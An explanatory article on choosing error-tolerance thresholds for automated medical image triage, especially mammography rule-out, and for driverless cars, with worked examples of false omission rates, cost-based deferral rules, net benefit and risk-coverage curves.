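# Setting Error-Tolerance Thresholds for Automated Medical Imaging and Autonomous Driving

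## What is being chosen when an error tolerance is set?

An error tolerance is the rate of mistakes that the people responsible for an automated system agree to accept in return for the work it does on its own. Hospitals face this choice when software reads X-rays and decides some of them without a doctor's review. Companies that run driverless cars, and the authorities that approve them, face it too. A stricter tolerance means fewer missed tumours or crashes, but radiologists have to read more X-rays, or cars stop more often and serve fewer streets.

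Medical imaging is the easier place to start, because the decisions come one at a time and someone can count them afterwards.

### From a score to an action

An image classifier is a program that assigns a numerical score to a picture. In breast screening, the picture is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and higher scores indicate a greater likelihood of cancer. Somebody has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to mammograms that score above or below it. In what radiologists call "rule-out", the software clears every mammogram below the threshold without a human reading it and passes the rest to a radiologist. Handing a case to a person instead of deciding it is called deferral. Computer scientists also speak of a "reject option", an idea that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace to work by Chow in 1957.

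Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer. The example is fictional, but the proportion is realistic. The prevalence, or share of people who have the disease, is 0.8%. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the programme starts with a cut-off of 10.

At that cut-off the software clears 5,956 mammograms, including 4 from women with cancer. Those 4 are false negatives, or missed cases of disease. Radiologists receive the other 4,044, of which 76 are from women with cancer and 3,968 are from healthy women. Those 3,968 are false positives, or false alarms. A false positive does little harm at this stage, because a radiologist would have read the mammogram even without the software.

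Four rates can be calculated from these counts. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, 76 of 80, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy women it does not flag, 5,952 of 9,920, or 60%. The automation rate is the share of all cases that the software decides without a person, 5,956 of 10,000, or just under 60%. The false omission rate is the share of cleared cases that have the disease, 4 of 5,956, or about 0.07%.

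Now the programme, short of radiologists, raises the cut-off to 25.

| | Cut-off 10 | Cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the software | 5,956 | 7,948 |
| Deferred to a radiologist | 4,044 | 2,052 |
| False negatives | 4 | 12 |
| False positives | 3,968 | 1,984 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 60% | 80% |
| Automation rate | 59.6% | 79.5% |
| False omission rate | 0.067% (1 in 1,489) | 0.151% (1 in 662) |

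Moving the cut-off halves the number of mammograms left for radiologists and triples the number of missed cancers. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, as usually happens when the cut-off moves and the software stays the same. The move cleared 1,992 additional mammograms, and 8 of those were cancers, or 1 in 249. The table doesn't show this rate, but it matters to anyone deciding whether the change was worth making. It is far worse than the 1 in 662 for all cleared mammograms, because the easy cases were cleared first and their large number lowers the average.

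Real software behaves the same way. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 past mammograms from one institution. Cancer was found within twelve months of 864 of them, or 0.76%. Mirai's scores run from 0 to 1. A cut-off of 0.05 would have cleared 36% of the mammograms, including 49 with cancer, for a false omission rate of 0.12%. A cut-off of 0.20 would have cleared 75%, including 223 with cancer, for a rate of 0.26%. By subtraction, 174 of the 44,093 mammograms between the two cut-offs had cancer, or 1 in 253. This was a simulation on old records, and radiologists had read every mammogram.

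### Why 99% sensitivity is not enough to know

A manufacturer might advertise that its software catches 99% of cancers. It is tempting to conclude that about 1% of the women it clears have cancer, but sensitivity is a share of the sick, and the cleared pile consists almost entirely of the healthy. To get from one to the other takes the prevalence and the specificity too. Writing *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and *p* for prevalence:

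false omission rate = (1 − *Se*) × *p* / [(1 − *Se*) × *p* + *Sp* × (1 − *p*)]

The error rate among people cleared is the number of missed cases divided by the number of people cleared. When the disease is rare, this rate is close to (1 − *Se*) × *p* / *Sp*, where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity and *p* is prevalence, so doubling the prevalence roughly doubles the error rate.

Counts make this easier to see. *Understanding test accuracy research*, an article on how to present such results, recommends a larger imaginary population when the disease is very rare, so this example uses 100,000 women, and software with 99% sensitivity and the same 60% specificity as before. In a screening population, 800 of the women have cancer. The software clears 8 of them along with 59,520 healthy women, a false omission rate of about 1 in 7,400. If the software is used unchanged in a clinic for women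 whom doctors already suspect of having cancer, and 40% of them do, it clears 400 women with cancer and 36,000 without, a false omission rate of 1 in 91. That is higher than the rate of cancer in the whole screening population, which is 1 in 125.

*How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to developing evidence for new tests, gives a similar example. When a test has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, its negative results are right 89% of the time if half the patients are ill, and 99% of the time if one in twenty is. The guide adds that sensitivity and specificity carry over between populations only if the settings and the patients are similar. The arithmetic above assumes that they are, but women with a palpable lump may well have tumours that are easier to see, in which case the software's sensitivity would change as well.

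Low prevalence can also make bad software look accurate. A program that cleared all 10,000 women in the first example without examining any images would be right about 99.2% of them. A false omission rate therefore means little without the prevalence. Mirai's rate of 0.26% at the higher cut-off is about a third of the 0.76% that clearing everyone would have produced.

Doctors find this kind of reasoning hard. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that stated a test's sensitivity, specificity and prevalence as percentages, and asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to be ill. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. They had some confidence in many of their wrong answers. When the researchers weighted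 each answer by how certain the participant felt, the wrong ones still outweighed the right ones on average. The sample is small, and the problems concerned positive results, whereas a rule-out scheme depends on negative ones. Still, a hospital committee that sees only a sensitivity figure probably shouldn't trust its intuition about the scans that the system clears.

### The cut-off, the resulting error rate and the tolerated error rate

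In conversation, "the threshold" can mean any of three things, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. The cut-off is a position on the software's scale. The resulting error rate is how often the software is wrong when that cut-off is applied to a particular population. The tolerated error rate is how much error people decide to accept.

Suppose the board of the fictional programme sets a tolerated rate of no more than 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared women. The cut-off of 10 meets this limit, with a rate of 1 in 1,489, but the cut-off of 25 does not. Some years later the programme starts inviting older women, and the prevalence doubles to 1.6%. The software and the policy stay the same. If sensitivity and specificity also hold, 8 of the 5,912 mammograms the software clears will be from women with cancer. That is 1 in 739, which exceeds the tolerated rate.

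A cut-off score does not translate directly into a risk. Setting a Mirai cut-off of 0.20 does not mean sending home women with a 20% chance of cancer. In the data that Bernstein and colleagues published, 1,430 mammograms scored between 0.19 and 0.20, and 8 of them (about 0.6%) showed cancer within the year.

Their two cut-offs were also chosen in different ways. They found 0.20 with Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is greatest. The formula weights a percentage point of each equally, however much harm a missed cancer or an unnecessary reading does. No one has to state a tolerated error rate to use it, so a hospital that adopted the cut-off would have accepted the resulting 0.26% rate without discussing it.

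Bernstein and colleagues based the cut-off of 0.05 on the requirement that the programme as a whole should miss no more cancers than it did when radiologists read every mammogram. At this setting, the software would have cleared 49 cancers, but radiologists had missed 19 of them anyway, so automation would add 30 misses. Radiologists had also missed 129 cancers among the mammograms that the software would have passed on to them, and with fewer, higher-risk mammograms to read, they might catch some of these. If they caught 30%, they would find about 39 more cancers, which would more than offset the 30 added misses. At a cut-off of 0.06, automation would add 40 misses and radiologists would find only about 36 more cancers.

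The researchers stress that the 30% figure is hypothetical. Their table shows that if radiologists caught only 10% of those cancers, the cut-off would have to fall to 0.03 to meet the same tolerance, and the automation rate would drop to 21%. If they caught 70%, the cut-off could rise to 0.09 and the automation rate to 53%. So a hospital that has decided what it will tolerate may still not know where to set the cut-off.

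Some methods take the tolerance as a direct input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) proposes one in which the user sets an acceptable error rate and the classifier defers as many cases as it must to stay within it. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. The method guaranteed an error rate of 2%, with 99.9% probability, while still deciding almost 60% of the test images. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv had the user fix the automation rate instead, and trained the network to make as few errors as possible at that rate. A hospital that has lost half its radiologists may reason in this second way. A plot of the error rate against the automation rate is called a risk-coverage curve.

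### Driving in the same terms

Much of this vocabulary also applies to cars. A driving system's software scores what its sensors pick up, and cut-offs help determine whether the car brakes. Failing to react to a cyclist is a false negative. Braking hard for a shadow is a false positive and, unlike an extra mammogram reading, can cause a crash if another car is close behind.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines three terms needed here. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task, on a sustained basis, within set conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of those conditions, such as the weather, the time of day and the area. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state of the vehicle that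 reduces the risk of a crash.

A company can reduce errors by narrowing its cars' operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they may drive themselves, much as a hospital can by adjusting a screening cut-off. Keeping the cars off the road in heavy rain reduces both errors and service, as does lowering the cut-off so that the software defers more films. But the company excludes a whole class of conditions in advance, while the hospital's software sorts individual cases as they arrive.

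Deferring a decision to a person is harder in driving than in medical imaging, where a mammogram can wait for days. Under the Commission's 2022 rules, a vehicle closing at 60 km/h on a car that cuts in front of it must avoid the collision if at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact. The formula behind that figure allows the ADS a tenth of a second to start braking, which leaves no time to consult anyone. When the vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD, it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition and warn its operator, if it has one. While the vehicle is then stationary, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes but may not drive the vehicle.

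Stopping also carries risk. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, meant to accompany new United Nations rules, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible ways for such a stop to end. A car stopped in a live lane at night is at much greater risk than one in a parking bay. In screening, by contrast, the worst result of deferral is usually that a radiologist makes the mistake instead.

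The other difficulty is deciding what to count. In screening, the natural unit is the mammogram, so an error rate is a fraction of cases. A car reassesses its surroundings continuously, and missing a pedestrian for an instant does no harm if the system detects the person a moment later, so the percentage of wrong decisions would be almost useless as a measure of safety. Engineers and regulators instead count harm per hour or per mile. In a footnote to the 2022 regulation, the European Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing an automated driving system to market, but manufacturers may justify a different measure. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, that rate would mean one death about every 2.7 years. The choice between hours and miles also matters. Ten million hours is 600 million miles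 at 60 miles per hour but 150 million for a shuttle that averages 15, so the same hourly rate allows the shuttle four times as many deaths per mile.

The 10⁻⁷ figure is a tolerated error rate, called an acceptance criterion in vehicle safety, which is the level of risk or performance a system must meet before release. An engineer cannot enter it into the car as a setting. Whether the car meets it depends on the crash rate that results from the many cut-offs in the software, and nobody can read that rate off a table of 114,229 past cases. A tolerance can also be a comparison. The UN rules require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported in June. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

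## How do the costs of a wrong call determine the threshold?

One way to set a tolerated error rate is to assign a cost to each kind of mistake and find the threshold with the lowest expected cost. The costs need not be in money, because only their ratios affect the result.

### Clear or recall

Imagine a breast-screening programme with no radiologists. Its software must either clear each woman or recall her, meaning call her back for further tests. Let p be the probability, given her mammogram, that she has cancer. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative (a missed cancer) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (recalling a healthy woman), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Clearing her costs p × C_FN on average, and recalling her costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Recall is cheaper when

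p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a missed cancer costs 100 and a needless recall costs 5. The threshold for recall is then 5/105, or about 4.8%, so a woman with a 4% risk of cancer is not recalled. One in 25 such women has cancer. Recalling all 25 would avoid a loss of 100 but lead to 24 needless recalls, at a total cost of 120.

Correct decisions have costs too, since a woman whose cancer is detected still faces treatment. The formula still works if C_FN is the cost of missing a cancer minus the cost of finding it, and C_FP is the cost of recalling a healthy woman minus the cost of clearing her.

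The 4.8% is a probability, not a score, so the programme still has to find the matching cut-off from past cases.

### Adding a radiologist

Now give the programme a radiologist who costs 1 per mammogram and, for the moment, never makes a mistake. Deferring a case costs d = 1, whatever the woman's risk. The cheapest policy is to

- clear her if p is below d / C_FN, which is 1%;
- recall her at once if 1 − p is below d / C_FP, which is 20%, so that p is above 80%;
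- defer to the radiologist in between.

The software needs very high confidence to clear a patient but much less to recall one, because a missed cancer counts as much as 100 readings and a needless recall only as much as five.

This is Chow's rule, extended to mistakes of unequal cost. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general form, in which the classifier defers if the expected cost of the best decision it could make alone exceeds d, the cost of deferring. When both mistakes cost 1, the classifier defers whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d.

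Deferring to a human makes sense only when it costs less than the system's best decision on its own. The expected cost of deciding alone is highest for a woman whose risk is 4.8%, where clearing and recalling her both cost about 4.8. If a human reading cost more than that, the programme would never defer. Likewise, a car should not hand control to a drowsy driver if waking them is more dangerous than acting on the software's best guess.

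### When the radiologist can be wrong

Radiologists miss cancers too. Suppose the radiologist would catch only 80% of the cancers that the software would miss, and never raises a false alarm. The expected cost of deferral is then 1 for the reading plus 0.2 × p × 100 for the cancers that both miss. Clearing has the lower expected cost when 0.8 × p × 100 is less than 1, so the clearing threshold rises from 1% to 1.25%. In general, the threshold is d / (s × C_FN), where s is the share of those cancers that the radiologist would catch.

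The upper threshold moves much further, from 80% to 16%. At a risk of 16%, immediate recall costs 0.84 × 5 = 4.2, and a reading costs 1 + 0.2 × 16, which is also 4.2. Above that level, the danger of the radiologist wrongly reassuring a woman with cancer outweighs the chance of sparing a healthy woman a recall. A programme that assigned needless recalls a higher cost than this example does would set the upper threshold higher.

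Here, s should be the radiologist's catch rate on cancers that the software scores low, which may be well below the rate on all cancers. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, tested a publicly available algorithm on 390 mammogram images from Emory University, 119 of which showed cancer. Radiologists had flagged 76% of the cancer images. At one cut-off, the algorithm would have cleared about 33 cancer images, of which radiologists had flagged about 17. At a stricter cut-off, it would have cleared 18, of which they had flagged 8. So s was around a half, and with the costs used above, the clearing threshold would be 2%. In the Mirai study, radiologists had caught 30 of the 49 cancers below the lower cut-off.

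Mastrianni and colleagues also proved that, for a wide family of statistical models, rule-out works better the more closely the radiologist and the software agree about the cancers, because the cancers the software clears are then largely ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. Agreement about healthy women makes rule-out work worse, because the software then removes fewer of the radiologist's false alarms. The Emory figures come from small numbers and old readings. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would judge images just as before if software had already removed the easy ones, which the researchers themselves think is unlikely.

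### Treatment thresholds and net benefit

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer proposed a version of the two-action rule for doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H / (B + H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who does not. This formula has the same form as the recall formula. In 1980 they added the option of ordering a test, which gave two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests in between.

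Net benefit turns the same reasoning into a score for comparing policies. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 as part of a method they named decision curve analysis. If t is the threshold probability and n the number of people screened,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The factor t / (1 − t) is the number of true positives that one false positive cancels out. In the fictional programme of 10,000 women from the previous section, a "positive" is a mammogram that goes to a radiologist, and we again assume that the radiologist catches every cancer. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 readings, t is 1%, and each needless reading cancels out 1/99 of a cancer found. If a missed cancer is as bad as 400 readings, t is 0.25%.

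| Net benefit per 10,000 women | Missed cancer = 100 readings | Missed cancer = 400 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 10 | 35.9 | 66.1 |
| Cut-off 25 | 48.0 | 63.0 |
| Radiologist reads everything | −20.2 | 55.1 |
| Software clears everything | 0 | 0 |

If a missed cancer is given the lower value, the programme should use the cut-off of 25, and reading every mammogram would be worse than reading none. If it is given the higher value, the programme should use the cut-off of 10. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about how bad each error is can see whether their disagreement changes the choice. The two cut-offs tie when a missed cancer is worth 249 readings, because moving from 10 to 25 saves 1,992 readings and misses 8 more cancers. In *An equivalent relative utility metric for evaluating screening mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone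 (2009) proposed using this kind of break-even ratio to compare screening methods when one finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

### The costs hidden in Youden's J

Youden's J, the formula behind Mirai's cut-off of 0.20, weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Among 10,000 women of whom 80 have cancer, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 0.8 missed cancers, and one percentage point of specificity corresponds to 99.2 false positives. Equal weighting therefore implicitly counts one missed cancer as heavily as 124 false positives.

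*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that choosing a cut-off with J always weights a missed case (1 − P) / P times as heavily as a false alarm, where P is the prevalence. A missed case therefore counts as much as three false alarms when prevalence is 25%, but only a third of one when it is 75%. J weights the two mistakes equally only when half the population is ill. Using J to choose a separate cut-off for each sex would treat a missed lung cancer as worse in women than in men because fewer women have the disease, a view Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding.

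With this ratio, the two-action formula gives a threshold probability equal to the prevalence, so J flags anyone whose risk is above average. The Mirai data fit this, since about 0.6% of mammograms just below the 0.20 cut-off showed cancer, compared with 0.76% overall.

The ratio hidden in J is sometimes reasonable. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) used the operating point of American radiologists in a large trial, assuming it was the best one for them, to estimate that finding a cancer was worth about 162 times as much as sparing a healthy woman a false alarm. Their estimates ranged from 66 to 227 depending on the method. At the trial's cancer prevalence of 0.59%, J's ratio is 168, which is close to the 162 they estimated. Smits accepts J for screening where a positive result leads only to a doctor's visit, and objects only to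 its use by default.

That agreement applies to recalls, though, and in a rule-out scheme a false positive only means that someone has to read the mammogram. If a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls, and a recall is even as bad as five readings, then a missed cancer is as bad as 810 readings. At Mirai's prevalence, using J means treating a missed cancer as equivalent to only 131 readings. A hospital that used J to decide which mammograms to leave unread would probably clear too many.

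### Can anyone state the costs?

The main objection to using costs to set the threshold is that nobody knows what a missed cancer costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv raise the same objection for driving, asking readers to imagine setting a cost for an autopilot that disengages. Franc and colleagues add that a mistake and a deferral may be measured in different units, such as years of life and hours of work. According to *Comparative Statistical Properties of Expected Utility and Area Under the ROC Curve* (Abbey, Gallas and colleagues, 2014), researchers who evaluate medical imaging have made little use of explicit costs, partly because the method requires values that people know or at least agree on.

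Some of the harms of a wrong call can be measured. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a systematic review for a Canadian task force, puts the loss of quality of life from a false-positive mammogram at 0.03 to 0.04, on a scale where full health is 1. If the worry lasted two months, the loss would equal about two days of full health. The harm of a missed cancer is harder to value, and people give very different answers.

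Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to choose between two versions of a bowel scan. One version would find one more cancer per 5,000 people but would also send more healthy people for a colonoscopy, and the researchers varied how many. The median professional accepted 1,250 needless colonoscopies to find the extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number offered, and 27 of the patients would not give up finding the extra cancer at any number offered.

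The patients probably didn't mean this literally. The researchers had told them that a colonoscopy perforates the bowel about once in 500 times, so 4,250 colonoscopies would injure eight or nine people. Someone who held to that ratio should also want to skip the standard scan. Assuming that colonoscopy misses no cancers, sending all 5,000 people straight to it would find the one or two that the scan misses, with about 3,200 extra false alarms for each.

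Smits seems too optimistic in arguing that it is enough to know which mistake is more important to avoid, without knowing precise costs. In both columns of the net-benefit table, a missed cancer counts as far worse than a needless reading, but the two columns lead to different cut-offs.

### Setting a target instead

The usual reply to the objection is to set a target instead of specifying costs. The target can be for the error rate, which Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer, or for the workload. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) treats a cap on deferrals as the natural choice when the main constraint is how fast people can process them, and notes that Chow had solved both this version of the problem and the fixed-cost version by 1957.

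An error limit has to specify which kind of error it covers. A program that clears everyone would meet a 1% limit on total errors, since only 0.8% of the women have cancer. Such a limit treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. *SCRIB* (Lin, Glass and colleagues, 2022) therefore lets the user set a separate limit for each class, such as each diagnosis. *MOBA* (2019) makes the related criticism that methods that cap deferrals still need the costs of the two kinds of mistake, or at least their ratio.

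Even a well-chosen target for error rate or workload implies a cost of deferral. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing a cost of deferral, an error rate or a workload leads to the same kind of rule: the system decides alone when a case's expected cost is below a certain level, and defers when it is above. If the cost of deferral is fixed, the level equals that cost. If the error rate or workload is fixed, the level is whatever meets the target, and it can be read as the implied cost of deferral.

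The fictional board that tolerated 1 cancer per 1,000 cleared women had to choose the cut-off of 10 over the cut-off of 25. In doing so, it valued a missed cancer at no less than 249 readings, the break-even figure. A programme with staff for only 2,100 readings would have to choose the cut-off of 25, which implies a value of 249 or less. If radiologists leave and a programme moves from 10 to 25, the implied value falls because readings have become scarcer, even though nobody considers cancer less serious than before.

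The tolerated rate is an average, so a system can meet it while clearing some cases that are riskier than the target. Franc and colleagues show that the risk at the cut-off is always at least as high as the target. A tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore usually implies that avoiding a missed cancer is worth fewer than 1,000 readings.

The same calculation can be done for real programmes. Dutch breast screening aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) had 21 Dutch radiologists rate how suspicious each mammogram looked during their normal work, then checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists had flagged 2.26% of 40,829 readings. Flagging another half a percentage point would have caught an estimated 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 readings, with about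 35 false alarms for each extra cancer. Flagging half a point fewer would have missed 0.27 more cancers per 1,000 readings and avoided about 18 false alarms for each one missed. Judging the current rate to be right therefore implies that detecting a cancer is worth somewhere between 18 and 35 false alarms.

van der Waal and colleagues judge the current rate to be about right because the curve of cancers found against readings flagged bends there. The bend shows that returns are diminishing, but not how many false alarms a cancer is worth. A programme that accepted the American estimate of 162 would look at the same curve and flag more women. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the studies followed women for different periods, but even the lowest American estimate, 66, is well above the Dutch range.

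A target of zero errors treats each error as infinitely harmful. In *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided the scores of two commercial mammography systems into three zones, for clearing, human review and escalation, and let the user set the boundaries from targets or from costs. When they required that no cleared case be a cancer, one system could clear 167 of 1,000 past cases and the other 290. The boundary for clearing is then the score of the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample, so one more case could move it.

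## How much work can be automated at a given error rate?

How much work a hospital can automate at a given error rate depends on how well the software's confidence scores identify its mistakes. If all the mistakes are among the few cases with the lowest scores, the hospital can defer those cases to clinicians and automate the rest. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the scores, deferring low-scoring cases removes correct decisions and mistakes in the same proportion, so the error rate on the remaining cases doesn't change.

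Selective risk is the error rate among only the cases that the machine decides itself. If software decides 600 of 1,000 scans and gets 12 of those 600 wrong, its automation rate is 60% and its selective risk is 2%. In a rule-out scheme, the only decision the machine can make alone is to clear a patient, so its selective risk is the false omission rate.

### Drawing the curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every possible automation rate. To draw one, an analyst needs a held-out set (cases with known answers that the developers did not use in training) and a confidence score for each case. Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest confidence score is the highest of these. The analyst then follows these steps:

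1. Run the software on every held-out scan, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Sort the scans from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list one scan at a time. At each step, the automation rate is the number of scans so far divided by the total, and the selective risk is the number of wrong answers so far divided by the number of scans so far.
4. Plot the pairs.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) applies this procedure to sets of 1,000 images, at every size from the single most certain image to all 1,000. For a smaller example, suppose the sorted list has ten scans and the software is wrong about the sixth and ninth.

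| Scans decided | Automation rate | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 2 | 20% |

A hospital that tolerates an error rate of 15% can automate 80% of these scans. A more cautious hospital that automated only 60% would have a higher error rate, because it would defer the seventh and eighth scans, which the software got right. Doku (2026) proved in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that a stricter cut-off never raises the error rate if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the cases above it, a condition these two scans break.

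### Ranking matters more than calibration

If the software had given the same answers but the two wrong ones had come last on the list, the hospital could have automated 80% of the scans with no errors, or 90% with an error rate of 11%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as a benchmark. If the software is right about a share *a* of all cases, the lowest possible selective risk at automation rate *c* is

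- 0, if *c* is no greater than *a*;
- 1 − *a* / *c*, if *c* is greater than *a*.

Software that is right 95% of the time could automate 96% of cases at an error rate of 1% if its confidence scores ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Real systems fall short of this, and Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes. Some images are too ambiguous for anyone to be sure of the answer. The model may be too simple for the task. Its confidence scores may rank its answers badly. The held-out set may be too small to measure performance reliably. The fifth cause is that training may have stopped short of the best solution, or the new images may differ from the old ones.

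Poor ranking is easy to confuse with poor calibration. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that it is right about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence. Many networks are overconfident, and a common fix is to adjust the scores, for example from 99% to 93%. But if the adjustment keeps the cases in the same order, the hospital will defer the same scans at any given automation rate, and the curve will not change. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant, brought the network's confidence much closer to its accuracy but left the curve almost unchanged.

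Calibration still matters to a programme that derives its cut-off from costs, but it doesn't determine how much work the software can take on.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested three image models on photographs of the retina from a collection of more than 242,000. A general-purpose model's probabilities were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points for diabetic retinopathy and 17 points for glaucoma. Yet at an error rate of 5%, counting both missed disease and false alarms, that model could automate 43.7% of the glaucoma photographs using its plain confidence score. No combination of model and method could automate more than 6.0% of the diabetic retinopathy photographs.

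The best glaucoma method the researchers describe automated 60.8% of the photographs at a 5% error rate. When it automated 90% of them, it got 10.8% of those wrong, so at least 80% of all its answers must have been right. If it had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have automated at least 84% of the photographs at the same 5% error rate. The 60.8% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same photographs on which they measured the result.

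### Better confidence scores

One way to improve the ranking is to train several networks on the same task and use them together as an ensemble. On CIFAR-100, this improved the curve more than anything else Rabanser and Papernot tried. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of three and five networks on twelve public collections of CT, MRI and X-ray images. They then trained a small additional network to predict whether the ensemble was wrong about a scan, based on the ensemble's average confidence and a measure of disagreement among its members. Compared with using the ensemble's confidence alone, this reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve, a common summary in which lower is better, by an average of 68.2%.

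That is a large improvement, but the area averages over every possible automation rate, and a hospital will use only one. On CT scans of bleeding inside the skull, the five-network version cut the area from 0.0221 to 0.0043. At the cut-off chosen for use, however, it deferred 7.4% of scans and got 4.6% of the rest wrong, while plain confidence deferred 4.6% and got 5.2% of the rest wrong. Both fell far short of the 99% accuracy target. On another head CT collection, the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 scans. With five networks, each method made two mistakes among the scans it decided, and the new method deferred two scans, compared with five for plain confidence.

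The paper's formula for disagreement between the networks is the entropy of their averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, the averaged confidence already determines this entropy, so the small network would learn nothing more from it. The abstract mentions variance between the networks, which would add information, and the code may have used that.

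Jebeli and colleagues found that disagreement among five ensemble members ranked errors worse than plain confidence did in all nine combinations of disease and model. The members shared one image-processing network and differed only in the final layer, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. Another technique ran the model on 20 slightly altered copies of each photograph, averaged the predictions, and deferred the photographs on which the predictions varied most. This worked for glaucoma but made the ranking worse for diabetic retinopathy, so a hospital can't assume that a confidence score that works for one disease will work for another.

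A cut-off that works on one hospital's images may not work on another's. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) trained software to sort retinal photographs from Bangladesh into nine diagnoses, and set the cut-off so that the software would be correct on 95% of the photographs it decided. On test photographs from the same source, it decided 88% and was correct on 94.7% of those. On two outside collections, it deferred more photographs, deciding 67% and 59%, but not nearly enough to maintain its accuracy on those it decided, which fell to 85.0% and 66.5%.

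### Three ways to count the cancers among cleared women

The Mirai study of 114,229 mammograms, 864 of them with cancer, is unusually useful because Bernstein and colleagues published the counts for many cut-offs, separating the cancers that radiologists had caught from those they had missed.

| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
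| – caught by radiologists | 30 | 141 |
| – missed by radiologists | 19 | 82 |
| Cancers radiologists missed among the mammograms not cleared | 129 | 66 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted rate, assuming a 30% gain | −0.02% | 0.14% |

The gross rate is the ordinary false omission rate. The net rate excludes cancers that radiologists also missed, since automation did not cause those misses. The adjusted rate also offsets the remaining misses with cancers that radiologists used to miss but might now find among the mammograms they still read.

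At the cut-off of 0.20, the 85,220 cleared mammograms include 223 cancers, of which radiologists had caught 141 and missed 82. Radiologists had also missed 66 cancers among the mammograms they would still read. If they now caught 30% of those, they would find about 20 more. The net increase would be 121 missed cancers (141 minus 20), or 0.14% of the cleared mammograms.

At 0.05 the same sum, 30 minus 39, comes out slightly negative, and the paper's abstract rounds the rate to zero.

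The adjusted rate is useful for judging the whole programme, but it does not measure an individual woman's risk. A woman cleared at the cut-off of 0.05 has a 0.12% chance of having cancer, however many cancers radiologists find in other women. Under the change, the 30 women whose cancers radiologists had caught before would be worse off, and 39 other women would be better off.

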